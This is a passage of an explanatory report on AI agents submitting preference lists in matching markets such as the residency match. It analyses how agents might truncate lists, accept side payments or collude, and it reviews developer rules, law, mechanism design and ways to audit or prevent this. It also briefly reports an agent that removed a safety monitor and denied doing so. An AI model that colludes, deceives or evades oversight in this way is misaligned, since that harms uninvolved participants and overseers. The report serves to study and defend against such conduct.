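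OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, covers this kind of mistake. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, under the October 2026 version, models should separate what a user said from what the model inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction. If something is unclear and a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. Suppose a doctor once asked for hospitals near her parents because her father was ill. An agent following these rules would check whether she still cared about the distance before moving those hospitals up her list.

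A doctor may also insist on a false list, for example by putting a safe hospital first because she thinks her favourite won't accept her. The agent should explain that this can't help her, and then do as she asks. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that supports this approach. According to the passage, a model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

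### Agents for receivers

A receiver's agent faces a conflict, because a false list may help its principal while harming other people. When hospital h1 listed only d2, it got its first choice, but d1 and d2 both lost theirs.

Most hospitals would give up very little by telling their agents never to truncate their lists. In the earlier example, a hospital valued its honest match at 80 and a better one at 100. If 1 percent of hospitals could gain that much by truncating, and their agents knew which ones, false lists would raise the average hospital's result from 80 to 80.2. Without that knowledge, truncating would usually leave a post empty. The few hospitals that could gain would give up more, but they would first have to find out that truncating would help them.

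A developer can't enforce honesty just by checking the list. A hospital that interviews sixty applicants and lists twenty may be truncating its list, or it may prefer to leave a post open and look for someone after the match. The agent often has to rely on its principal to say which applicants are acceptable.

Developers can more easily control what the agent does on its own initiative. They can stop it from searching for false lists that would benefit its principal, asking other agents for their principals' rankings, or recommending where to shorten a list based on information that applicants gave in confidence. A hospital could still shorten its own list, but it would have little idea where to end it.

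### Agents asked to be accomplices

Suppose student B's agent offers student C's agent 10 to list university W first. If C's agent accepts, C might lose a better place at university V. C's agent may not know how likely that is, and B's agent has a reason to understate the risk.

The agent should therefore never accept such an offer without its principal's consent. A general instruction to negotiate or to get the best result is too vague to count as consent, since few people giving it would expect their agent to sell a place on their list. C needs to know what the false list would contain, which university C might lose by submitting it, how likely that loss is, who is paying and when, and whether the rules allow it. If C agrees, the money should go to C and not to the company that runs the agent.

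Even asking about a deal can do damage, because it may reveal C's true preferences. Cornelißen describes a rule in the new Model Spec that information suited to a private answer may not belong in a message to somebody else. In OpenAI's example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. An agent should take similar care with a doctor's fifth choice, since hospitals could use it to decide where to truncate their lists. The safest default is for an agent not to discuss lists with other participants' agents.

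C's consent covers only the risk to C. V would get its last choice instead of its first, and V has agreed to nothing.

### Whether a false list is a lie

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what an agent should do when its principal knowingly tells it to submit a false list.

On one view, the agent owes its loyalty to the principal. A person selling a house expects the estate agent to keep the lowest acceptable price secret, and a hospital might expect the same loyalty from its agent. If a procedure rewards false lists, its designer is responsible for fixing it, and an agent that refuses to submit them only puts its client at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for obedience, which is that OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's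 view of what is good for society.

Another view is that the agent owes honesty to the operator and the other participants. The NRMP asks both sides for their true preferences, and everyone relies on those answers when treating the result as stable. If a receiver with one place truncates its list, the result remains stable as long as the place is filled, but if it stays empty, the receiver may form a blocking pair with a doctor it rejected. Several other kinds of lie can also make the result unstable. The doctors harmed by these lies never agreed to compete against a hospital's software.

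A third view is that submitting a list is a move in a game, not an assertion. In Gale and Shapley's original procedure, receivers answer offers as they arrive, and h1 can reject d1 without stating whether d1 is acceptable. A truncated list makes a computer issue the same rejection, so it is hard to see why writing the rejection down in advance would be a lie. Similarly, bidders in an auction where winners pay their own bid routinely offer less than they think the object is worth, and this is not considered lying.

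This argument is strong where the operator only asks for a list. It is weaker where the form asks for true preferences, and it fails if participants have to sign a statement that the list is honest. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe a similar statement in procurement, a certificate in which bidders attest that they have not consulted their competitors. Bidders can still talk, but prosecution is easier because a false certificate is itself an offence. In the residency match, "certifying" a list only confirms that it is final.

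Even where the argument works, it shows only that submitting a false list is not lying. The list may still break a rule or hurt somebody. The argument also doesn't cover what an agent says outside the list. An agent makes a false assertion if it tells an applicant she is at the top of the hospital's list when she isn't, or assures the operator that a truncated list is complete.

A reasonable default is for the agent to submit its principal's true list, and to depart from it only if the principal gives an explicit and informed instruction, the rules allow it, and the agent doesn't have to vouch for the list. A developer who gives more weight to the doctors' losses could have the agent refuse even then, and the average hospital would lose little.

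### What the developers' rules imply

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models many agents run on, both publish rules that bear on the question. Neither set settles it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own firm rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. An agent must stay within a scope agreed with its user, even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest. The scope covers the goals the agent may pursue, the money it may spend and when it must stop and ask. Any sub-agents must work within the same scope. The agent may not deceive unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise it. Under these rules, an agent with no instructions about deals could not start making them. In a similar example from OpenAI, a model may advise a user on a conflict with a colleague but may never message the colleague on its own initiative.

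The October 2026 version keeps this order of authority but organises the rules around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes attending to the people affected and following professional norms. Both values give an agent reasons to object to a false list. But Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) says most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the rule on controlling side effects. An agent following the new version would probably warn a hospital about the effects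 of truncating its list and then comply, unless the law or a firmer rule forbade it.

The new version also has a note against bypassing restrictions through delegation or indirect action. A hospital's agent that may not falsify its own list therefore may not ask a nurse's agent to submit a false one.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. The match operator and other participants are normally not principals. The January 2026 version says that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. A hospital's agent could therefore favour the hospital but could not mislead an applicant.

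The constitution sets a higher standard of honesty than many people set for themselves. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage that contrasts this standard with the common belief that white lies are acceptable. But the standard applies to sincere assertions, and arguing an assigned side or playing a role doesn't count as lying. It therefore forbids a false list only if the list is a sincere assertion, which the third view denies. Claude would have to weigh the harm to the doctors separately.

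A developer can't assume that models will follow either document. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Constantin recalls that an OpenAI agent had recently removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Written bans on collusion also had mixed results in the market experiments. Limits that the software enforces, such as having no channel to other agents and no means of payment, are more dependable than instructions.

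### When one provider serves many participants

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has well-developed rules on divided loyalty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the work. Without the principal's consent, the agent may not accept a benefit from a third party for that work, act for someone whose interests are opposed, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else. Consent counts only if the agent has disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's decision.

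The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool that can't be an agent in law, so any duties fall on the people and companies behind it. A company that agrees to act for applicants, subject to their control, may owe them these duties, while one that only sells software may owe no more than its contract promises. Both might call their product an agent, so principals should find out which kind of company they are dealing with.

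Clients on the same side can have conflicting interests. In the four-university example, u1 and u2 could each gain by lying only if the other was honest, so a provider advising both would have to decide which one gained. It could propose that they take turns, but it would then be arranging a deal between competitors.

Serving both sides is more dangerous. Suppose a provider acts for ward w1 and all the nurses, and w1 wants n1 to submit the false list that harms n2 and n3. Telling n2 about the plan would betray w1's confidence, but keeping quiet would mean working against n2 with information that n2 had supplied. When an agent can't give one client the facts needed for consent without breaking its duty to another, it has to decline at least one of the jobs.

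A provider that serves several clients in the same match has a conflict of interest when it combines their lists or gives one client advice that depends on another's list. Two hospitals can use the same model safely if neither one's data can reach the other's agent. Before an applicant hands over a ranking, a provider should therefore disclose whether it also serves hospitals in the same match, who pays it, whether agents for different clients share any memory, and whether it will use this year's lists to train next year's agents.

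The developers' rules address part of this problem. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI barred its models from pursuing revenue for any model provider as a goal of their own. Anthropic's constitution lets a business restrict what Claude does for users but not turn Claude against their basic interests. A matching company would violate that limit if it told Claude to sacrifice one applicant's interests for a paying hospital, but Claude could apply the limit only if it could tell what the instruction was for.

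### The rules of the residency match

Participants in the American residency match sign an agreement with the NRMP that makes ranking someone a binding commitment. If an applicant and a programme match, the programme has to offer the post and the applicant has to take it unless the NRMP grants a waiver. This makes it harder to carry out deals that depend on switching partners after the match. It also helps to hold an accomplice to a bargain, because C could not return to V without a waiver.

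The agreement also lets applicants and programmes express interest in each other, but neither may solicit a statement that implies a commitment. A programme may not ask applicants how they will rank it or where else they have applied. Because these rules bind the participants, a programme can't avoid them by having its agent ask an applicant's agent.

The rules also forbid a programme and an applicant from contracting for a post in that year's match before the results, and require a participating programme to offer all its posts through the match or another national matching plan, with limited exceptions. North hospital's early contract with Davis would normally break both rules, as would hiding a post to fill it privately afterwards.

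These bans do not make every false list a violation. A programme doesn't have to rank everyone it would accept, so truncating its list is hard to distinguish from ordinary choice. The rules on persuasion and early contracts concern dealings between programmes and applicants, and don't plainly cover two applicants who agree to change their lists. But the NRMP can investigate irregular behaviour connected with submitting a list, which might cover such an agreement. It can bar violators from future matches, a serious penalty for a doctor who needs a residency to practise.

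### Competition law

Congress gave the residency match an antitrust exemption in section 207 of the Pension Funding Equity Act of 2004. Medical residents had sued in 2002, alleging that the match and the institutions behind it kept their pay down. A federal court dismissed the main claims after the law passed. The section makes it lawful under the antitrust laws to sponsor, conduct or take part in a residency matching programme, or to agree to do so. It also bars the use of evidence of that conduct to support antitrust claims in federal court.

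The exemption covers only graduate medical education, so a match for other jobs can't rely on it. It excludes any agreement between two or more programmes to fix residents' stipends or other benefits. It neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes agreements between hospitals to submit false preference lists. A hospital could argue that submitting a list is part of participating in the match, while a doctor could answer that Congress protected the match, not secret deals to distort it. The rule on evidence might make the doctor's case harder to prove. In May 2025 a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the exemption, after the committee had asked the NRMP and other organisations for documents.

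Outside the exemption, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including agreements between employers competing for workers. European law has a similar ban. Idowu and colleagues report that in 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a combined €329 million for a cartel that included a promise not to poach each other's employees.

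Using software to carry out an agreement is no defence. In 2015 the US Justice Department prosecuted David Topkins, who had agreed with other online poster sellers to fix prices and then wrote code to do it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee under the firm's control, so the firm is liable for what the algorithm does. If two hospitals' agents exchanged messages and agreed on false lists, the hospitals could not safely assume they were protected because no humans had talked to each other.

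Hospitals that use the same software without agreeing to anything are in a different position. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs in that case did not rely on the hotels pooling confidential information through the software. Pooling was central to the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. Both cases concern prices, so they don't settle how a court would treat rankings. But they suggest that a provider that merges hospitals' current lists to advise each of them runs a greater legal risk than one that advises each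 hospital from that hospital's own data.

Since January 2026, California has banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement in restraint of trade. The law covers prices and commercial terms such as output, but it is doubtful whether a preference list counts as either.

A principal who discovers that its agent has joined an unlawful deal may have a reason to report it quickly, because many competition authorities give immunity to the first cartel member to confess. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck manufacturer MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. The principal or its lawyers should decide whether to report, and the 2025 Spec likewise barred models from whistleblowing on their own initiative.

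Investigators may struggle to work out why an agent made a deal. Idowu and colleagues point out that it is extremely hard to trace a collusive outcome to particular parts of a model or its training, and that a developer can change an agent slightly and release it as a new one. The principal's instructions are easier to examine. OpenAI's 2025 Spec recommends recording an agent's scope in a structured form, with fields for the tools it may use, its spending limit and when it must stop. For a match, the record could also name the person who approves the final list and state whether the agent may contact other participants.

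## Changing the matching procedure and testing it with agents

The operator of a match cannot see what participants tell their agents, but it chooses the procedure, decides which lists to accept and controls who sees the results.

### Changing the rules around deferred acceptance

The doctors should propose. Because each doctor wants only one post, no doctor acting alone can then gain by lying about their preferences. No stable procedure can fully rule out such gains for hospitals with several posts. Hospitals do worse when doctors propose, but in the residency data this affected very few of them.

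If a public rule can settle the receivers' rankings, the operator can work them out itself from exam scores, distance or a lottery, so receivers have no list to falsify. A school could still pay a pupil to submit a false list, just as nurse n1's false list helped ward w1 even though the ward's own list was true. Pupils could also still collude with one another, and families may try to cheat on the rule, for example by giving a false address. Receivers would also no longer be able to use their own judgement, so a residency programme couldn't rank applicants by interview.

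The operator could instead require receivers to rank every proposer. This prevents truncation but not permutation, and it commits hospitals to accepting doctors they would have refused. The operator should not extend the requirement to proposers, because long proposer lists tend to give receivers more than one stable partner.

Most lies that are profitable depend on knowing other participants' lists, so the operator should keep the lists sealed before and after the match. It should let participants change their lists until the deadline and give nobody a certified copy, so that an accomplice cannot prove that it kept a promise. If the operator also tells participants only their own results, an escrow cannot easily check the other matches. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar remedy in container shipping, where the European Commission made companies stop announcing price rises they were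 not bound to carry out. Secrecy makes it harder for participants to check the operator's work, so an independent auditor should rerun the match from the original lists.

Registering agents would show the operator which participants share a provider. But Sun and colleagues point out that a registry can tie an agent to an identity without limiting how much influence one party gains from extra identities. A match can limit the number of lists by verifying every doctor and hospital, but one company could still serve many of those participants under several names. The registry should therefore record who owns each provider and which clients' data that provider stores together. A doctor who asks a general chatbot for advice at home could still easily leave it off the form.

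Bans on side payments and early contracts, like those in the residency match, let the operator punish deals but do not help it detect them. In the priced version of Gale's market, students B and C together gain 40 when C steps aside. If the operator caught one such deal in 50, their combined penalties would have to exceed 2,000 to outweigh that gain. Exclusion from the match might cost a doctor that much. A ban must also allow legitimate offers, such as a signing bonus for a doctor the hospital wants to hire.

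Improving the wording of the instructions takes almost no effort. In *Engineering Simplicity*, explaining that a rejection only sends a student on to the next school nearly eliminated ranking errors. An operator can honestly tell proposers this, but it cannot honestly tell receivers that ranking truthfully is always their best strategy. It can warn receivers that cutting too many names from their lists may leave a post empty, and it can publish how rarely truncation would have helped in past years.

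### Priorities without cycles

Even with fixed priorities, one student can step aside for others, as C did in Gale's market. Whether this can help them depends on how the universities' priorities fit together. When each university has one place, an Ergin cycle consists of three students $i$, $j$, $k$ and two universities $a$, $b$ such that

$$i \succ_a j \succ_a k \quad\text{and}\quad k \succ_b i.$$

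Here $i \succ_a j$ means that university $a$ ranks $i$ above $j$. Gale's market contains such a cycle, because V ranks the students A, C, B, while U ranks B above A. When the students submit honest lists, C's application to V makes A and B lose their first choices, and C doesn't keep its place at V. C can therefore help A and B without worsening its own match by never applying to V.

Priorities are acyclic if they contain no such cycle. *Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities* (Ergin, 2002) proved that deferred acceptance is strongly group strategy-proof for the proposers if and only if priorities are acyclic. It is also efficient if and only if priorities are acyclic, meaning that no other matching would help one proposer without hurting another. *Comment on “Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities”* (Narita, 2021) found two mistakes in the proof and gave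 a new proof of the theorem.

Efficiency prevents this kind of collusion. Proposers can gain without leaving a liar worse off only by exchanging partners in a circle, and if such an exchange existed, the honest matching would not have been efficient. Pycia and Ünver (2021) describe strong group strategy-proofness differently, as individual strategy-proofness combined with non-bossiness, which means that no student can change what others get while keeping the same place. Acyclic priorities guarantee non-bossiness.

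With one place per university, priorities are acyclic if each student's rank differs by at most one between any two universities. Gale's market doesn't meet this condition, because B is first at U and third at V. If V and W both ranked the students A, B, C, the cycle would disappear. A and B would then get their first choices with honest lists, so C would have nothing to offer them.

Acyclic priorities rarely arise by chance. *The Large and Likely Inefficiency of Stable Matching Mechanisms* (Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the probability that priorities are acyclic when every school ranks the students at random. The probability is 19 percent with three students and three schools, about 0.5 percent with four of each, and about one in 280,000 with five of each. The paper also models schools that combine a common score with independent judgements. This makes their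 priorities more similar, but the probability still falls to zero as the market grows unless the common score alone determines the rankings.

An operator therefore has to set priorities that contain no cycles, most simply by ranking students by the same exam score or lottery number at every school. This rules out giving students priority at a school because they live nearby or have a sibling there. When schools have several places, a cycle causes trouble only if other students could fill the remaining places, so some differences between schools' priorities may be harmless.

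Ortega and colleagues' results also show how many students could gain from accomplices under other priorities. In large markets with random preferences and priorities, nearly every student could move to a better school at the same time without hurting another student. In New York's high school match, about 2 percent could. Students who get their last choice can never gain in this way.

More similar priorities can reduce these gains, but not reliably. In simulations with up to 1,000 students, giving the common score three quarters of the weight cut the largest group of students linked by possible exchanges to about 18 percent of the market. When students' preferences were as similar as the priorities, many students wanted the same schools and envied one another's places, and the group covered over 98 percent of the market once the market had 700 students.

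Acyclic priorities also let the operator replace the full list with yes-or-no questions like those in *Engineering Simplicity*. This procedure is obviously strategy-proof, which means that at any point where a participant could first lie, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of lying. The operator asks a student about a school only when she has top priority there. If she says it is not her favourite, she keeps her claim to it until she takes it or gets something better. An agent can see that honesty is safe without predicting what anyone else will do.

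### Top trading cycles and serial dictatorship

If the operator can give up stability, it can use top trading cycles to prevent students from helping one another, whatever the priorities are. The operator draws an arrow from each student to their favourite remaining school and from each school to the remaining student it ranks highest. Some of the arrows must form a circle. Every student in a circle gets the school their arrow points to. The operator then removes those students and the seats they took, and repeats the process.

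In Gale's market, the first circle runs from A to U to B to V and back to A. A and B get their first choices and C gets W. This is the matching that C's lie produced under deferred acceptance, but now C does not have to lie.

*Local Priority Mechanisms* (2023) notes that top trading cycles is group strategy-proof in the strong sense and that deferred acceptance is not. In top trading cycles, students in the first circle get their favourite schools, and nobody outside the circle can break it by changing a list. A member who broke it would either lose their favourite school or have to get it some other way. If no member loses, the members must still make the same trades, which leaves the same schools for everybody else. The same argument applies to each later circle.

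The matching is unstable because C prefers V to W and V prefers C to B. Top trading cycles also gives universities a reason to lie if they submit their own rankings. If V put C first, C and V would form a circle by themselves, and V would get its second choice instead of its last. The procedure is therefore better suited to schools with fixed priorities than to hospitals.

The same method works when participants bring something to exchange, such as a house. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, 2026) proves that it is the only procedure for such exchanges that meets three conditions. Nobody ends up with something worse than they brought, no two people would both like to swap afterwards, and no group has an obvious way to manipulate the procedure by lying. A lie is obvious if it improves the best or the worst results the group could get.

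Serial dictatorship is a simpler procedure in which the operator puts the students in order and each takes their favourite of the places left. Later students cannot affect earlier ones, and an earlier student can help a later one only by taking a place they like less. The result is stable if every school ranks the students in the order the students choose. Otherwise, a school may prefer a student who chose too late to get in.

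| Procedure | Can one proposer gain by lying? | Can proposers help others without getting a worse partner? | Is the honest outcome stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | Yes, if priorities contain a cycle | Yes |
| Top trading cycles | No | No | Not always |
| Serial dictatorship | No | No | Only if the receivers' priorities fit the order |

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance would also leave C with nothing to sell in Gale's market, but a single student can sometimes gain by lying, and the resulting matching may be unstable. Ortega and colleagues prove that in large random markets, every efficient procedure that leaves no student worse off than under deferred acceptance helps almost everyone. They suggest choosing among these procedures by how fair they are and how easy they are to manipulate.

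### Selling an early turn

These protections assume that nobody pays anybody else. Suppose Maya and Noah choose between two schools, X and Y, and Maya chooses first.

| Student | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 60 | 50 |
| Noah | 100 | 20 |

Without payments, Maya takes X and Noah gets Y. But Noah can pay Maya 30 to take Y instead. Maya then has Y, which is worth 50 to her, plus 30 in money, for a total of 80 instead of 60. Noah has X, which is worth 100 to him, minus the 30 he paid, which leaves him with 70 instead of 20. Any payment between 10 and 80 would benefit them both.

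With only two students, nobody else loses, but a third student can. Suppose Omar chooses after Maya and before Noah, there is a third school Z, and Omar prefers Y to Z and Z to X. Without payments, Maya takes X, Omar takes Y and Noah gets Z. If Noah pays Maya to take Y, Noah gets X and Omar gets Z, losing his first choice because of a deal he had no part in. Even when nobody loses a place, such deals favour families who can pay, which may defeat the purpose of a public school system.

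Switching between deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and serial dictatorship would not prevent the sale, because all three give the same results when both schools rank Maya above Noah. These priorities are acyclic, so requiring acyclic priorities would not stop paid deals either.

*Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000) shows that the problem is general. A rule is bribe-proof if nobody can profit by paying somebody else to misreport. Schummer proves that if there are finitely many outcomes and people's possible valuations vary continuously, no one's report can affect how well anyone else does under a bribe-proof rule. In that setting, a matching procedure is not bribe-proof if one person's list can determine whether another gets a place they both want.

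Making payments difficult prevents some deals, but the theorem still holds if part of every bribe is lost. Noah would pay up to 80 and Maya needs more than 10, so their deal would fail only if at least seven eighths of the payment was lost.

Schummer assumes that the two people trust each other and know each other's valuations. If Noah doesn't know what Maya wants, she could take his money for choosing Y even if she already preferred Y. Schummer also discusses Crémer's result that, for decisions with two possible outcomes, some rules that use payments to reward honesty resist bribery by pairs who don't know each other's valuations. Groups of three can still manipulate these rules. The difficulty of bribing someone whose valuations are unknown is another reason to keep preferences sealed.

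### Why an audit of the lists can fail

An operator might look for manipulation by counting the hospitals that have more than one stable partner. In the three-doctor market, this works only if the lists are honest.

| Submitted lists | Result if doctors propose | Result if hospitals propose | Hospitals that seem able to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | d1-h1, d2-h2, d3-h3 | d1-h2, d2-h1, d3-h3 | 2 |
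| h1 lists only d2 | d1-h2, d2-h1, d3-h3 | d1-h2, d2-h1, d3-h3 | 0 |

With honest lists, the auditor would warn that h1 and h2 could gain by lying. Once h1 has lied and both have gained, the warning disappears. This happens whenever all the receivers cut their lists just below their best stable partners. The shortened lists rule out every stable matching that is worse for any receiver, so only the receivers' best stable matching is left.

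Collusion by proposers can be just as hard to see. When C lists W first in Gale's market, all three students get their submitted first choices, so the auditor would not even find an exchange that could help anyone.

Unsuccessful lies are easier to notice than successful ones. If a hospital cuts its list too short, it may end up with an empty post and then hire a doctor it had interviewed but not ranked. Auditing only such cases would mostly catch hospitals whose lies failed.

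### What other data could reveal

Interview records and past lists show whether a hospital has changed its behaviour. A hospital that usually ranks 50 of the 60 doctors it interviews may have a good reason to rank only 20 this year. But the operator has more reason to ask why if the hospital shortened its list when it hired a new provider, and the provider's other clients did the same.

The operator can also look for collusion by checking where each match falls on the hospital's list. A hospital with one post that cuts its list just below its best stable partner, and gets that partner, always matches with the last name on its list. Suppose 5 percent of one-post hospitals normally match with the last name on their list. The operator would then expect two cases among 40 such clients of one provider. If the clients' results were independent, eight or more cases would occur by chance less than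 once in a thousand times. But a provider that knew about this test could pad the end of the list with a few doctors who would never apply to the hospital. The test would also miss the small permutations described earlier, because they do not shorten the list.

Similar lists from one provider's clients are weaker evidence. Sun and colleagues warn that agents sharing a model, prompts or sources may make the same mistakes, and hospitals may also agree about who the best doctors are. A better test is whether one client's list depends on another's. The auditor could rerun h1's agent with the same information about h1 but without other clients' data. If h1's list then became longer, the provider would have to explain why. The provider would need to keep its prompts, data and model version, and the auditor would need several runs because a model may give different answers each time.

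Even a fairly accurate test would flag many honest programmes. Suppose 50 of 5,000 hospital programmes submit false lists, and a test catches 80 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 40 dishonest programmes and about 248 honest ones, so only about one in seven of those flagged would have lied. The operator should therefore investigate flagged programmes rather than punish them on the test result alone. Auditing some programmes at random would also make it harder for agents to learn which patterns to avoid.

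### Measures proposed for AI agents

Penalties work well in simulations where a program can detect the misconduct. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which learning algorithms set prices for competing platforms and settled on collusive ones. When the researchers penalised any platform that charged more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, and it approached zero as the penalty grew. A match operator has no such benchmark, because it does not know what an honest list would have looked like.

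Rewarding informers relies less on the operator to detect collusion. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such rewards in *Breaking the Secret*, using teams of simulated and physical robots. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins, and an agent that reports collusion can collect a reward from the deposits. The informer must also put down money that it loses if the report is false, and encryption hides its identity. They report that the system suppressed collusion and kept performance close to its level without collusion, and that running the payment contract cost about 30 cents.

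Colluders can respond by taking deposits from one another. Suppose C expects 10 from B for stepping aside and has given B a deposit of 50, which C loses by reporting the deal. The reward for reporting would have to exceed 60. A reward that large also attracts false reports. If the operator wrongly believed 5 percent of them, lying would be unprofitable on average only if informers risked losing at least 3.16 on each report.

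The operator should pay only for reports made before the match, because otherwise C could collect from B and then claim the reward as well. It should also ask for evidence, such as messages or an escrow contract, because an agent's own account of a deal is difficult to verify. Idowu and colleagues note that agents that drifted into collusion may be unaware of it and so unable to report it. The reward would not affect receivers who truncate their preference lists separately, since they have no deal to reveal.

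Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Banerjee for pricing agents. The operator promises to compensate the first seller to leave a price cartel for the income it loses if the others punish it by cutting their prices. In theory, sellers then rush to leave and the operator never has to pay. In a match, a hospital that broke a turn-taking agreement could also need protection in later years, but the operator would find it hard to measure the other hospitals' punishment.

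*Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) changes the procedure for auctioning identical items when collusion is suspected. A classifier, a program trained to sort bidders, labels some of them as colluders. The auction sets one price using only the other bidders' bids, serves those bidders first, and offers any leftover items to the suspects at the same price. Colluders cannot gain by misreporting if the labels are right, and honesty is still the best strategy for everyone else even if some labels are wrong. In simulations, the auction performed consistently well even with simple classifiers.

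Kudva and colleagues find that labelling an honest bidder as a colluder does more damage than missing a real one. In a match, if the operator moved suspected hospitals to the back of the queue, wrongly suspected ones would lose doctors who preferred them, and those doctors and hospitals would form blocking pairs.

Other proposals limit what agents can do. Idowu and colleagues suggest restricting messages to what the task requires, delaying feedback, hiding identities and mixing models from different developers. A match with sealed lists already has some of these features. Hiding identities would be impractical where hospitals interview applicants, and studies disagree about mixing models. The operator can block agents from using its own message system, but it can't block their email.

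### An experiment with agents on both sides

None of the experiments described so far gave agents on both sides a chance to collude before submitting lists to deferred acceptance. An experiment to test this could use markets with eight proposers and eight receivers, each seeking one partner. It would need eight conditions to cover every combination of whether agents can chat, whether they can make payments, and whether they share one provider. Agents that share a provider would run on the same model and could consult a shared store of clients' preferences, while agents from several providers would run on different models with separate data.

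1. Draw preferences, with a money value for each partner, and keep markets in which some receivers have two stable partners and some proposers could gain from an exchange. Add control markets that offer neither opportunity.
2. Give each agent its principal's values, the rules and the goal of getting its principal the best result. Do not mention collusion.
3. In the chat conditions, let agents message anybody on either side for ten rounds.
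4. In the payment conditions, let agents make binding offers that depend on the final match. Provide a standard form for offers so that agents can use it without chat.
5. Collect all the lists at once, run deferred acceptance and carry out the payments.
6. Run deferred acceptance again with true lists, then replace one false list at a time with the true one to find out which lies changed the result.

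The researchers should use the same preferences in all eight conditions and save every message, offer and list. The shared data store would make lying easiest, so a further condition should run the agents on one model but keep their data separate, to show whether any effect came from the model or from pooling the data.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False lists | Share of lists that differ from the true preferences, counted separately for each side and for truncation and permutation |
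| Better partners gained | Share of markets in which false lists get a liar, or somebody who made a deal with one, a better partner than honest lists would |
| Blocking pairs | Average number per market, judged by true preferences |
| Losses to outsiders | Total value lost by agents who submitted true lists and took part in no deal, without subtracting other outsiders' gains |

False lists in the control markets would show how often agents make mistakes. The main measure should be whether agents get better partners, because a false list can be accidental or have no effect. The researchers should compare whole markets, since one agent's lie can change the results of the other 15 agents.

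To estimate the number of markets needed, suppose false lists succeed in 10 percent of markets in the condition with no chat, no payments and several providers, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 20 percent. The usual approximation for comparing two shares is

$$n = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of markets per condition and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. For a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise, $z_1$ is 1.960 and $z_2$ is 0.842. This gives 197 markets per condition.

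The three main comparisons test the effect of adding chat, payments or a shared provider to that starting condition. Dividing the 5 percent false-positive risk among them raises $z_1$ to 2.394 and the number of markets needed to 262 per condition. The eight conditions would then need 2,096 runs and 33,536 lists, plus the control markets. This estimate is probably too high, because reusing the same preferences should make the comparisons more precise. A pilot could replace the assumed 10 percent with a measured rate.

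*Engineering Simplicity* aims for 50 markets per condition. With that many, the researchers could reliably detect a rise from 10 percent only if the rate reached about 32 percent, even if they made just one comparison. Rare collusion would be even harder to rule out. If false lists never succeeded in 262 markets that all offered an opportunity to collude, the true rate could still be about 1.1 percent.

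The same setup could separately test each of the operator's remedies, such as clearer wording, sealed preferences, a ban on payments or a reward for informers. It could also keep the receiving hospitals' agents and their memories for ten simulated years while bringing in new proposers each year. That would show whether they learn from experience to truncate their preference lists, which a single match cannot show.
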